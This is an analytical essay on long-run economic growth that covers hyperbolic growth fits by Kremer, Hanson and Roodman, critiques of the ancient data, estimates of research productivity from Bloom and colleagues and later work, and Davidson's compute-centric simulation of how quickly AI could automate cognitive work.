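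Two random rankings of five regions would match only once in 120 times. But Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which could explain its earlier farming without any effect of population on invention. The match gives some support to Kremer's mechanism, though five cases cannot show how strong the effect was or whether it made growth accelerate smoothly.

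### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson modelled output instead of population. He started with DeLong's (1998) million-year series, which combined population estimates with guesses about income per person. He replaced the oldest figures and extended the series back to two million BC, then fitted his three modes of steady growth to the whole record.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
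| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. Some of that advantage comes from flexibility, because the model has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three.

Farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the same factors gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which is where Hanson got his two-week estimate. The calculation assumes that two past transitions, or three counting the much earlier growth of animal brains, are a fair sample of future ones. Hanson also fitted a version in which four modes add together, and its estimates of the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years. Across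 the two versions, his dates for the next transition ran from 1963, which had already passed, to 2162.

The industrial mode in the table grows about 11% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. Hanson explained this by saying that industry was still gradually taking over from farming and would be halfway there in 2020. At the halfway point, his formula makes total growth the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year. Actual growth is about 3%, so the first prediction to be tested from his preferred version was much too high.

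### Roodman's random histories

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) returns to the hyperbola and adds randomness. In its model, growth has a part that rises with the size of the economy, a constant part that allows for decay, and a random part. Shocks have lasting effects, because a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. Roodman simulated twenty histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE.

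Roodman's preferred estimate of *b* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold. In half of the simulations starting from actual 2019 output, output reaches infinity by 2047. Davidson used the fitted model to estimate the first year of 30% growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

Roodman also tried other data:

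| Data used | Median year of infinite value |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE (preferred) | 2047 |
| Same, with the oldest figures cut by 63% and later ones by less | 2050 |
| Same, with the oldest figures multiplied by 2.7 and later ones by less | 2043 |
| Output since one million BCE | 2041 |
| Output since one million BCE, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2000 only | 2031 |
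| Output from 10,000 BCE to 2000, using DeLong's series | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

The predicted date of the explosion is fairly stable when the ancient figures change, but much less so when the recent ones do. With data up to 2000, the median is 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data pushes it back 16 years, to 2047.

The starting date also affects whether simulated output takes off. When Roodman fitted the model to a million years of data and simulated history from the beginning, output never took off in about 98% of the runs, but it almost always did when he started in 10,000 BCE. The equation also fits world income per person badly. When Roodman fitted it to that series, the median simulated path exploded by 6600 BCE. The good fit for total output therefore depends heavily on population growth, which accounted for most growth in output until the last century or two.

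Roodman's simulations with several inputs show why he emphasised instability. In one pair of runs, he started the economy with 0.03117 units each of capital, skills and technology, then with 0.03107 units of each. The first economy exploded around 1800, and the second stayed poor. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, output took off and then collapsed to zero. Accelerating growth in the past is therefore compatible with a model in which output never reaches infinity.

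### Growth has fallen behind the curve

Roodman tested the model by refitting it at each date, using only earlier data, and checking where the next observation fell among the simulated paths. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. Since 1960, growth has been slower than the earlier data implied. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so these long runs of each count against it. Davidson attributes the recent shortfall mainly to the demographic transition, which the equation leaves out.

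This shortfall has a large effect on the forecast. The model calculates growth from the level of output, not from recent growth. Because output in 2020 was far higher than in most of the twentieth century, the model's median growth rate for 2020 is 7%, more than twice the actual trend. In the formula for the time left, with *b* at 0.55, 7% growth in 2020 leads to infinite output 26 years later, in 2046, almost exactly the date Roodman's model gives. With 3% growth in 2020, output would become infinite around 2081, and growth would reach 30% around 2075.

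Going from 2% growth (roughly the rate in frontier economies) to 7% takes about as many doublings of the growth rate as going from 7% to 24%. The model therefore assumes that about half of the acceleration has already happened. The half it skips is the slower one, because in a hyperbolic process each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the one before.

Davidson corrected for this with what he called a growth-multiplier model. It starts from the current growth rate. Each time output rises by a set factor, the model multiplies the growth rate by a number drawn at random from the changes in the historical record. This delays the median date for 30% growth by about 40 years. The median is about 2075 if current growth is taken to be 3.5%, the recent world average, and 2110 or later if it is taken to be 2%. Davidson warned that such corrections may go too far if recent growth has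 been unusually slow.

Even the corrected dates are poor forecasts of when AI will transform the economy. The curve could apply again only once AI had made it possible to accumulate labour, and it doesn't show when that will happen. It is more useful as a guide to what might happen afterwards, though AI workers might multiply and improve much faster than people did.

In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity in many countries and periods rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, so its growth rate slowly falls. In the equation above, that is a *b* of −1 for productivity. Professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than an exponential one. The finding does not directly contradict Roodman's estimate, which is for total output, but it makes his accelerating curve a weak default for the next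 few decades.

### How good the ancient figures are

Garfinkel's 2020 critique, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, starts with the quality of the data. Many of the ancient figures are guesses or interpolations between guesses, and he doubted that they could establish how growth changed before about 1500.

Roodman estimates world output in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion by multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. Most of his early population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Other published estimates rarely differ from each other by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak confirmation because historians have copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

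Income is even harder to estimate. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of world income per person up to 1500 cover only the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Roodman filled in the years between by assuming that income rose and fell with population. As a result, his series shows world income per person falling from 551 to 541 dollars during the fourteenth century, although historians think that incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death. Maddison's estimates and those from DeLong's method differ even in the direction of change between the years 1 and 1000. Maddison's fall slightly, from 467 to 453 dollars, while DeLong's rise from 404 to 494.

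The oldest numbers can be off by far more. Hanson took an estimate of half a million people around 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that the area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

Roodman gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones, and his results barely changed when he scaled the ancient figures up or down. The results therefore don't depend much on whether all the old figures are too high or too low. But this test doesn't address Garfinkel's objection, which is about whether growth rose steadily between the invention of farming and 1500 or hardly rose at all. The scaling changes gradually over time, so it leaves the bumps and flat stretches in the series roughly where they were.

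### One smooth climb or a few steps

Kremer's population table can be used to compare the two possibilities. Before 1500, output grew mostly because population did, so population is a reasonable stand-in for output. The last column shows the growth that von Foerster's formula, extended back before the year 1, gives for each period.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Recorded growth per year | Growth in the formula |
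|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BC | 4 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 4000–1000 BC | 7 | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.13% |
| 1500–1800 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.28% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 0.59% | 0.58% |
| 1900–1990 | 1,625 | 1.32% | 1.36% |

The formula fits the recorded growth rates remarkably well from 1500 to 1990. Between 4000 BC and 1500, it predicts that the growth rate rose almost sixfold, but the recorded rate goes up and down with no clear trend, even though population grew about 60-fold. Taken at face value, the table suggests that growth rose more in two steps, one with farming and one after 1500, than in a smooth climb. But the early rows are the least reliable, so they cannot settle which pattern is right.

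Garfinkel proposed such a step, with the growth rate rising slowly over several centuries around the industrial revolution and showing no strong upward trend before that. Davidson accepts that a single slow step is compatible with the rise in growth between 1500 and 1900, but thinks this view probably needs another step for the start of farming. Garfinkel also argued that new ideas were not the main cause of growth before the industrial revolution. If he is right, Kremer's mechanism cannot explain most of the record, even where the curve fits.

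Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *b* equals 1. Any *b* above 0 still leads to infinity, and Roodman's own estimate was 0.55. He is right that rejecting 1 does not rule out hyperbolic growth. But fitting a single curve to a series with two upward steps would also produce a positive *b*, so his estimate does not show that the climb was smooth. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, judged the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the record as a whole, though I think Garfinkel has the stronger argument for the period before 1500.

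Better evidence about that stretch would do the most to distinguish the two views. If growth accelerated smoothly, it should have been several times faster between 1000 and 1500 AD than between 4000 and 1000 BC, and archaeologists might be able to detect a difference that large without relying on interpolated totals. More comparisons between isolated regions would also help. On Kremer's account, regions with more people should have progressed faster long before any industrial revolution. If growth instead rose in a step that depended on particular institutions or resources, it need not have been related to population size.

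If increasing returns drove a smooth acceleration, then AI that makes labour accumulable again should restart it, and the historical *b* gives some idea of the pace. If growth rose in steps, we can estimate only roughly how often they occur. Two steps in 12,000 years would imply about a 1% chance of another by 2100, if steps arrive at random over time. But output has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, and at 3% a year it will double three more times by 2100. If the chance of a step depends on doublings of output instead of years, it rises to about one third. Two cases are too few to tell which measure is right.

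The last step up in growth raised the rate about tenfold, and another of that size would take world growth from 3% to 30% a year. But the last step took about four centuries, and if the next were as slow, growth would still be far below 30% in 2100. Davidson points out that anyone who rules out another step has to explain why growth jumped before but will not jump again.

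## Measurements of research productivity across the economy

Whether growth keeps accelerating once AI does both production and research depends on *r*, the returns to research. The value of about one third in the examples above comes from American data. The best-known analysis of those data is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2017, final version 2020). It found that research had become much less productive in almost every area studied. People have since used this result to argue that AI will speed up growth, that it won't, and that growth will fade without AI.

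### Counting researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If raising crop yields by 2% a year used to take 100 researchers and now takes 200, research productivity has halved. In Romer's model this ratio is constant, so measuring it also tests the model.

Bloom and colleagues calculate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. If such graduates earn $100,000, a laboratory that spends $10 million counts as 100 researchers, even if it employs only 60 people and spends the rest on equipment. Less talented researchers count for less, as long as laboratories pay them less. Dividing by consumer prices instead would make research look less productive than it is, because pay rises with technology and the same staff would cost more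 every year.

By this measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. TFP growth declined somewhat over the same period, so research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year, which halves it every 13 years. Nearly all of the fall comes from the rise in effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

### From falling productivity to β and *r*

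In the equation for new ideas, technology grows at the rate $\delta L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so dividing by the number of researchers leaves $\delta A^{-\beta}$. Research productivity therefore falls at β times the growth rate of technology, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{\text{yearly fall in research productivity}}{\text{yearly growth of technology}} = \frac{5.1\%}{1.5\%} = 3.4$$

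and *r* = 1/3.4 = 0.29. In the 2020 version, β is 3.1 and *r* is 0.32. With β at 3.4, every doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain about ten times as hard.

Setting λ to 1 assumes researchers never duplicate each other's work. When Bloom and colleagues set it to 0.75, they estimated that research productivity fell by 4.1% a year. This lowers β to about 2.7, but *r*, which is λ divided by β, stays at about 0.28.

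### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

If researchers are spread over more and more products, as in the "Schumpeterian" models, research productivity could fall in economy-wide figures while staying constant for each product. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual products, diseases and companies.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β | *r* |
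|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – | – |
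| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – | – |
| Company sales | Three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though chips have the lowest β in the table. Each improvement made the next one only slightly harder, but transistor counts grew about 35% a year, so these small increases in difficulty added up quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept expanding chip research because better chips are useful almost everywhere.

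The *r* of 5 for chips doesn't apply to the economy, because doubling the transistors on a chip far less than doubles the world's output. The *r* based on TFP is the relevant one for the conditions on explosive growth in the whole economy.

The crop results depend on what counts as research. The table includes only research on the seeds themselves. Adding research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the fall in research productivity for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold. Cotton is the one clear exception among the crops, because with this broader measure its research productivity rises about 1.7-fold instead of falling.

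In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured research output in new drugs and years of life saved instead of percentage growth. For each published cancer trial, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But the number had risen in the decade before 1985, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder. The size of the decline also depends on how research effort is measured. If every cancer publication counts, and not just trials, research productivity fell only 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

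The company data cover publicly traded American firms. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them and stayed roughly constant in fewer than 5%. These data are probably the weakest evidence, since sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and companies often grow fastest when they are young. Bloom and colleagues also left out firms in decades when their sales shrank. Counting those decades as 1% growth reduces the fall from 9-fold to 8-fold.

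*Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth comment on the paper, questions whether percentage growth is the right benchmark for judging if ideas are getting harder to find. If researchers add the same absolute amount to crop yields every year, the percentage gain shrinks even though the work has not become more difficult. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the objection doesn't explain the whole decline. Constant absolute gains from a constant number of researchers would make β equal to 1, well below 3.4. The drug figures also show that the absolute number of results for a given effort has fallen.

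### Why λ and β are hard to separate

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the American data and estimated *r* much more precisely than λ or β. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew 5.15% a year and TFP 1.41%. When both grow at steady rates, any λ and β in the right ratio fit equally well. The table shows four such pairs and what each implies if the number of researchers suddenly increases tenfold and then grows as before.

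| λ | β | Immediate speed-up in progress | Eventual gain in technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 1 | 3.7 | 10-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 32-fold | 1.9-fold |

The last three rows all have an *r* of 0.27, so their long-run predictions are the same, but their short-run predictions differ by a factor of ten. That difference matters a great deal if AI expands the research workforce within a few years.

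In these data, the ups and downs of actual growth do little to distinguish the rows, though in principle they could. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of about 0.974, and Erdil and colleagues show that a correlation ρ multiplies the effective sample size by 1 − ρ². The 67 yearly observations therefore have an effective sample size of about three. The best fit is a λ of 1.33 and a β of 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5.

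The data can't rule out the first row of the table, in which technology improves at a fixed rate whatever researchers do. If research had no effect, a statistical test would still show at least this much evidence of one about 13% of the time. Erdil and colleagues conclude that other evidence is needed to support the belief that more researchers drove American productivity growth. Assuming λ is above zero, they estimate *r* at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues found.

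Dividing one growth rate by the other, the method that gave the 0.27 above, can also give very inaccurate estimates when growth is not steady. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues got an *r* of 2.4 with this method and 0.83 with a full statistical fit.

### Disputes over what to count

In 2021, Guzey and co-authors argued that the results depend too much on the choice of research measure, especially for chips. Erdil and colleagues think their own results strengthen this criticism, since a good measure of research should have shown a clearer connection with TFP.

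Bloom and colleagues had tried six measures for chips. Research productivity fell 8-fold when they scaled each company's research by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, and about 350-fold when they counted only Intel and AMD. The corresponding values of *r* run from about 7 down to 2.6. All six measures show a large fall, so the criticism weakens the estimates of *r* more than the claim that research productivity declined.

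Leaving out cases in which a new technology replaced an old one may also make research look harder than it is. The switch between technologies makes these cases hard to measure. Bloom and colleagues, for example, wanted to include the falling price of light but could not work out which research to count, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

TFP is uncertain too, because statisticians infer it from other figures. Depending on the data, Chinese TFP grew by 3.6% a year or hardly at all between 1978 and 2004. American figures are less disputed, but according to Jones, they include gains from talented people moving into better-suited jobs. If those gains do not count as technology, *r* falls from 0.29 to about 0.22.

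### Whether researchers became less able

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, offer a different explanation for part of the decline. People who are good at research tend to choose it first. As the research workforce expands, laboratories have to hire people with less talent for research, so output per researcher falls even if the problems are no harder. Using data on earnings and on the share of workers in research, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially.

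Bloom and colleagues believed that their measure already accounted for differences in researchers' ability, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to it. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu's work as a reason to think this correction is too small. The two groups disagree partly about whether pay tracks research ability closely enough.

If Ekerdt and Wu are right, this part of the decline is temporary, because researchers' average ability should stop falling once the share of people in research levels off. They find that allowing for the fall in ability nearly doubles the long-run growth in income per person that semi-endogenous models predict. Since that growth is *r* times the growth of the workforce, *r* would also nearly double, from about 0.3 to almost 0.6.

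The higher figure would also be more suitable for AI. Copies of an AI system are equally able, so adding more would not lower the workforce's average ability.

### Fewer ideas, or less growth from each idea

Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) measured ideas separately from growth, using patents. They matched patents to all private American employers from 1977 onwards. The figures here come from the May 2026 revision of the paper, which was first released in 2025.

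Patents per dollar of research across firms in general rose about 1.5-fold between the late 1970s and the 2010s, after adjusting for consumer prices. Adjusting for researchers' pay, as Bloom and colleagues did, would probably make the rise larger. The number of patents frequently cited by other firms also rose per dollar spent. Patents per dollar fell only among publicly traded companies. Those companies' share of American patents has shrunk from 63% to 55%, so studies that rely on them miss a growing part of the country's research.

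Fort and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s the same increase brought nearly 5% more. This is some of the independent evidence that Erdil and colleagues asked for, because it shows ideas increasing with research effort. It doesn't prove that the spending caused the patents, since firms may spend more when they see promising opportunities. The estimate is also for single firms and may differ from the λ of a whole economy.

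Fort and colleagues then looked at whether patents still lead to growth. In the first five-year period, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. In the last period, from 2012 to 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The decline was in the part of growth that firms had in common and that their own patents did not explain. Fort and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including changes in competition and fewer benefits from other firms' ideas.

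This seriously challenges the usual interpretation but does not settle the matter. A count of patents measures how much researchers add to the stock of ideas, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure the percentage by which technology improves. If the stock of patents quadruples while patents per researcher rise 1.5-fold, each researcher adds a smaller percentage to the stock than before, so β is still positive, at about 0.7. The results are therefore hard to reconcile with a β of 3.4 for patents, but they are compatible with diminishing returns in general.

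The steady link between patents and growth comes from comparing firms with one another, and a firm with new patents may grow by taking customers from its rivals. In that case, patents could still predict which firms grow even if they raise total output less than they used to. Patents also leave out ideas that firms keep secret.

Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell, and were recovering by the end of the data. Fort and colleagues read this as a sign that a new field brings a burst of ideas and then matures. They cite similar recent work, including a 2025 study of the drug industry in which Teng found that chemists discover fewer new molecular groups than they used to but make up for this by combining known ones. If this is how research works, β depends on how often new fields open up,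 and a constant β is only an average over past bursts.

### One finding, three forecasts

Forecasts of stagnation use the equation most directly. If research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady, growth will slow when the workforce stops expanding that fast. Bloom and colleagues call this the "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. They suggest it may help explain the slow productivity growth of the fifteen years before their paper.

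Falling research productivity alone does not imply stagnation, since research productivity fell 41-fold while growth continued. The forecast of stagnation also depends on the supply of researchers growing more slowly and on machines not replacing them. Population projections support slower growth in the supply of researchers in the long run, but the share of people in research could keep rising for decades. If Ekerdt and Wu are right about researchers' ability, growth would also settle at nearly twice the rate implied by the usual estimate.

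Sceptics about explosive growth use the same measurements to argue that research problems will get harder and offset the extra effort from AI. This is correct for a one-time increase in effort. Suppose AI suddenly makes the research workforce ten times as large, after which it grows at its old rate. With λ at 1 and β at 3.4, TFP growth jumps from 1.5% to 15% a year, then halves in a little over two years and is back to about 3% after ten. Technology ends up about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a large gain, but the explosive growth does not last.

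The sceptics' argument therefore holds only if the AI workforce no longer grows quickly after the initial jump. To keep TFP growing 15% a year, research effort would have to grow about 51% a year, doubling every 20 months. No human workforce could grow that fast. The 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s doesn't rule out such growth for an AI workforce, because higher output pays for more computers but no longer leads to more people.

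The case for acceleration starts from this difference. If a shortage of researchers limits growth, AI can remove the limit, but only if the AI workforce keeps expanding as output rises and *r* is greater than *f*, the weight of fixed inputs such as land. The estimates of *r* above range from about 0.2 to almost 0.6. All of them exceed 0.1, the usual weight for land, but several are below Kremer's high estimate of one third. The measurements therefore support acceleration but do not guarantee it, and they apply only if AI can do all research and production.

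More researchers also need more equipment. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research equipment is 0.7 to 0.8, which makes them complements. If the two have equal weight in research, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise research effort only 5- to 16-fold with the same equipment. This limit could slow the first years of an acceleration considerably, but it matters less later because a growing economy can build more laboratories.

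For growth to accelerate, new ideas must also keep raising output. If Fort and colleagues are right that growth has slowed for reasons other than a shortage of ideas, AI could produce far more inventions without a matching rise in growth. The outcome would depend on whether AI also removed whatever has been holding growth back, which their data do not identify.

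## Simulations: the compute-centric model of AI takeoff

The returns to research affect whether growth would accelerate once AI did all production and research, but not how soon AI could do that work. Davidson designed his takeoff simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, to estimate the timing. His approach, which he calls compute-centric, assumes that with 2020 algorithms, some amount of computing power, however large, would have been enough to train AI that could do all cognitive work, and that better algorithms only reduce this amount.

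### How the simulation runs

Developers train an AI system by running calculations on huge amounts of data. The effective compute in the largest training run is

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{dollars spent} \times \text{operations per dollar} \times \text{efficiency of algorithms}$$

An operation is one piece of arithmetic. If the algorithms of 2025 get as much out of one operation as those of 2020 got out of ten, that operation counts as ten. The simulation repeats five steps for each short period of time:

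1. Multiply the three quantities to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Work out what share of cognitive tasks an AI trained with that much could do, and whether there are enough chips to run the copies needed to replace people.
3. Hand those tasks to AI in three places: the production of goods and services, research on chips, and research on algorithms.
4. Calculate world output and research effort from the available people, equipment and AI.
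5. Use semi-endogenous equations to turn research effort into better chips and algorithms, let spending on chips rise with output, and start again.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents the model as three production functions, one for each area where AI takes over tasks. The human workforce and the general level of technology follow preset paths, so the model leaves out any effect AI might have on research outside computing.

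The full-length *Takeoff speeds report* explains the feedback with a simplified equation for research effort:

$$I = L^{1-m}\,C^{m}$$

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *m* the share of research tasks that AI does. Suppose human effort on algorithms grows 25% a year and effective compute grows 100% a year. With no automation, total effort grows 25% a year. When AI does a quarter of the tasks, it adds as much to the growth of effort as a 25% rise in human researchers would. When it does half, effort grows 62.5% a year. With Davidson's value of 1.25 for the returns to software research, the efficiency of algorithms then improves 78% a year instead of 31%, once the running total of research is also growing at the faster rate. Effective compute therefore grows faster, which automates more tasks.

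The full model treats tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about two thirds, so the tasks that people still do limit the gains from automating the others. Some tasks also need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AI with no additional equipment would raise world output about 6-fold and speed up progress in chip research about 100-fold. In software research, the equipment is computing power for experiments.

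Davidson sets spending by a rule in which governments and companies "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Spending on chip research then grows 17% a year instead of about 4%, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit. He chose such rates by looking at earlier expansions, including American defence and space research after the Second World War and, for chip production, wartime munitions output, which mostly grew 20–45% a year.

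### The distance from 20% to 100%

Davidson's takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends at 100%. He counts as cognitive anything that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, including a plumber's choice of which pipe to replace. He weights each task by its share of what people earned in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations that made it a priority could make the necessary changes within a year.

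The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for it, and 50% was too high, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then. AI that could do 20% of the tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output.

The effective-compute gap is the number of times more effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks than for 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 10,000. He puts full automation at 10<sup>36</sup> operations with 2020 algorithms and the 20% level at 10<sup>32</sup>, while the largest publicly known training run in mid-2022 used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. He considers any gap from 10 to 100 million plausible, because the evidence is indirect:

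| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Brain size and ability, in people and other animals | About 100 |
| Gains from larger language models, and the spread of difficulty across tests | About 100,000 |
| Some tasks may need training on months-long problems, others on problems lasting seconds | Over 100,000 |
| Firms find it hard to automate only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |

The brain estimate starts from studies linking a 10% larger brain to about five more IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", Davidson calculates that a brain ten times the size would gain 120 points, enough to go from doing few jobs to doing nearly all of them. An AI model ten times the size needs about 100 times the training compute.

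In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected to this use of the evidence. Compared with people, AI is far better at some tasks than others, so progress along one scale, such as IQ or skill at Go, gives at most a minimum for the gap. A forecaster with several such minimums should use the largest, not average them. The objection is strong, and Davidson himself notes that the brain comparisons ignore AI's uneven abilities. It suggests a wider gap and a slower takeoff. But Davidson's point about partial automation still favours a narrower gap. Firms usually take decades to reorganise work around a machine that does part of a job, and in a fast takeoff they would not have time.

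### From the gap to a number of years

A simple calculation leaves out automation and counts only growing human investment. After the wake-up, worldwide spending on chips grows 22% a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 31%. If chip performance per dollar improves 40% a year on average, these continuous growth rates add up to 93%, which multiplies effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

Developers can also get a one-off tenfold gain by using a larger share of the world's chips for a single training run. A gap of 10,000 then leaves a factor of 1,000 for the other three sources, which takes

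$$\frac{\ln 1000}{0.93} \approx 7.4 \text{ years}$$

Davidson rounds his version of this to eight years. A gap of 100 gives about two and a half years, and a gap of 100 million gives about 17.

The full simulation includes further delays, such as the time before faster research spending affects chips. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, it gives a takeoff of about 12 years without automation, and about five years when AI can take over tasks in production and research.

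Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. The median falls to about three years for two reasons. The procedure redraws inputs if they imply that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which lowers the typical gap to about 2,000. In some runs, AI research is also easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up its own development when takeoff begins.

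### Where the returns to research come from

The model needs a value of *r* for chips and another for algorithms. Both are much higher than the one third that economists find for the whole economy, because each describes a single fast-improving technology.

For chips, Davidson calculated *r* by dividing the growth of performance per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending, which he took from Bloom and colleagues' data and extended. From 1970 to 2008, performance per dollar grew 61% a year and cumulative spending 8.5%, so *r* was 7.1. From 2008 to 2018, it was 4.3. He used 5.2, the figure for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. In the simulation, *r* falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

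Davidson's evidence on algorithms was much weaker. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on an image-recognition test halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 52% a year. Judging by a count of authors in computer vision, adjusted for pay, research effort grew about 20% a year, which gives an *r* of roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25 because researchers get quick feedback on an established test, and he expected slower progress towards a kind of AI that nobody had built. Cotra had made the same adjustment.

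The random runs use values from 0.8 to 5 for algorithms. This range includes 1, the threshold above which software progress would speed up by itself on fixed hardware. Switching between 1.25 and 2.5 moves the date of full automation by about three years.

### Three years, with a wide spread

The table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming full automation arrives by 2100. For his own estimates, Davidson adjusts the simulated results to account for things the model leaves out.

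| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Simulation, chip and software research | Davidson's estimate, whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

Takeoff within chip and software research lasts longer because AI would probably reach 20% of that work first. Davidson's own range is wider at both ends because he adds some chance of a sudden jump in ability and expects practical delays to lengthen most takeoffs by about 30%.

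The development version of the model's website gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for full automation, compared with 2.9 years and 2043 in Davidson's summary. These differences are small compared with the spread in the table.

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The total compute needed for full automation mattered most, followed by the gap. The third most important input was how much researchers get in one another's way as their number grows, and the fourth was the returns to software research. The evidence is also weakest for the first two. When Davidson lowered the median compute requirement from about 10<sup>36</sup> operations to about 10<sup>31</sup>, the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033.

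If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation sooner, because AI good enough to help with research arrives earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by about three years.

The model also gives growth rates for the world economy. Those below follow from the median doubling times across the runs.

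| Years before AI can do all cognitive tasks | World output growth per year | Algorithms double in efficiency every | Chip performance per dollar doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 2.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 5 | 8.6% | 2.4 years | 2.7 years |
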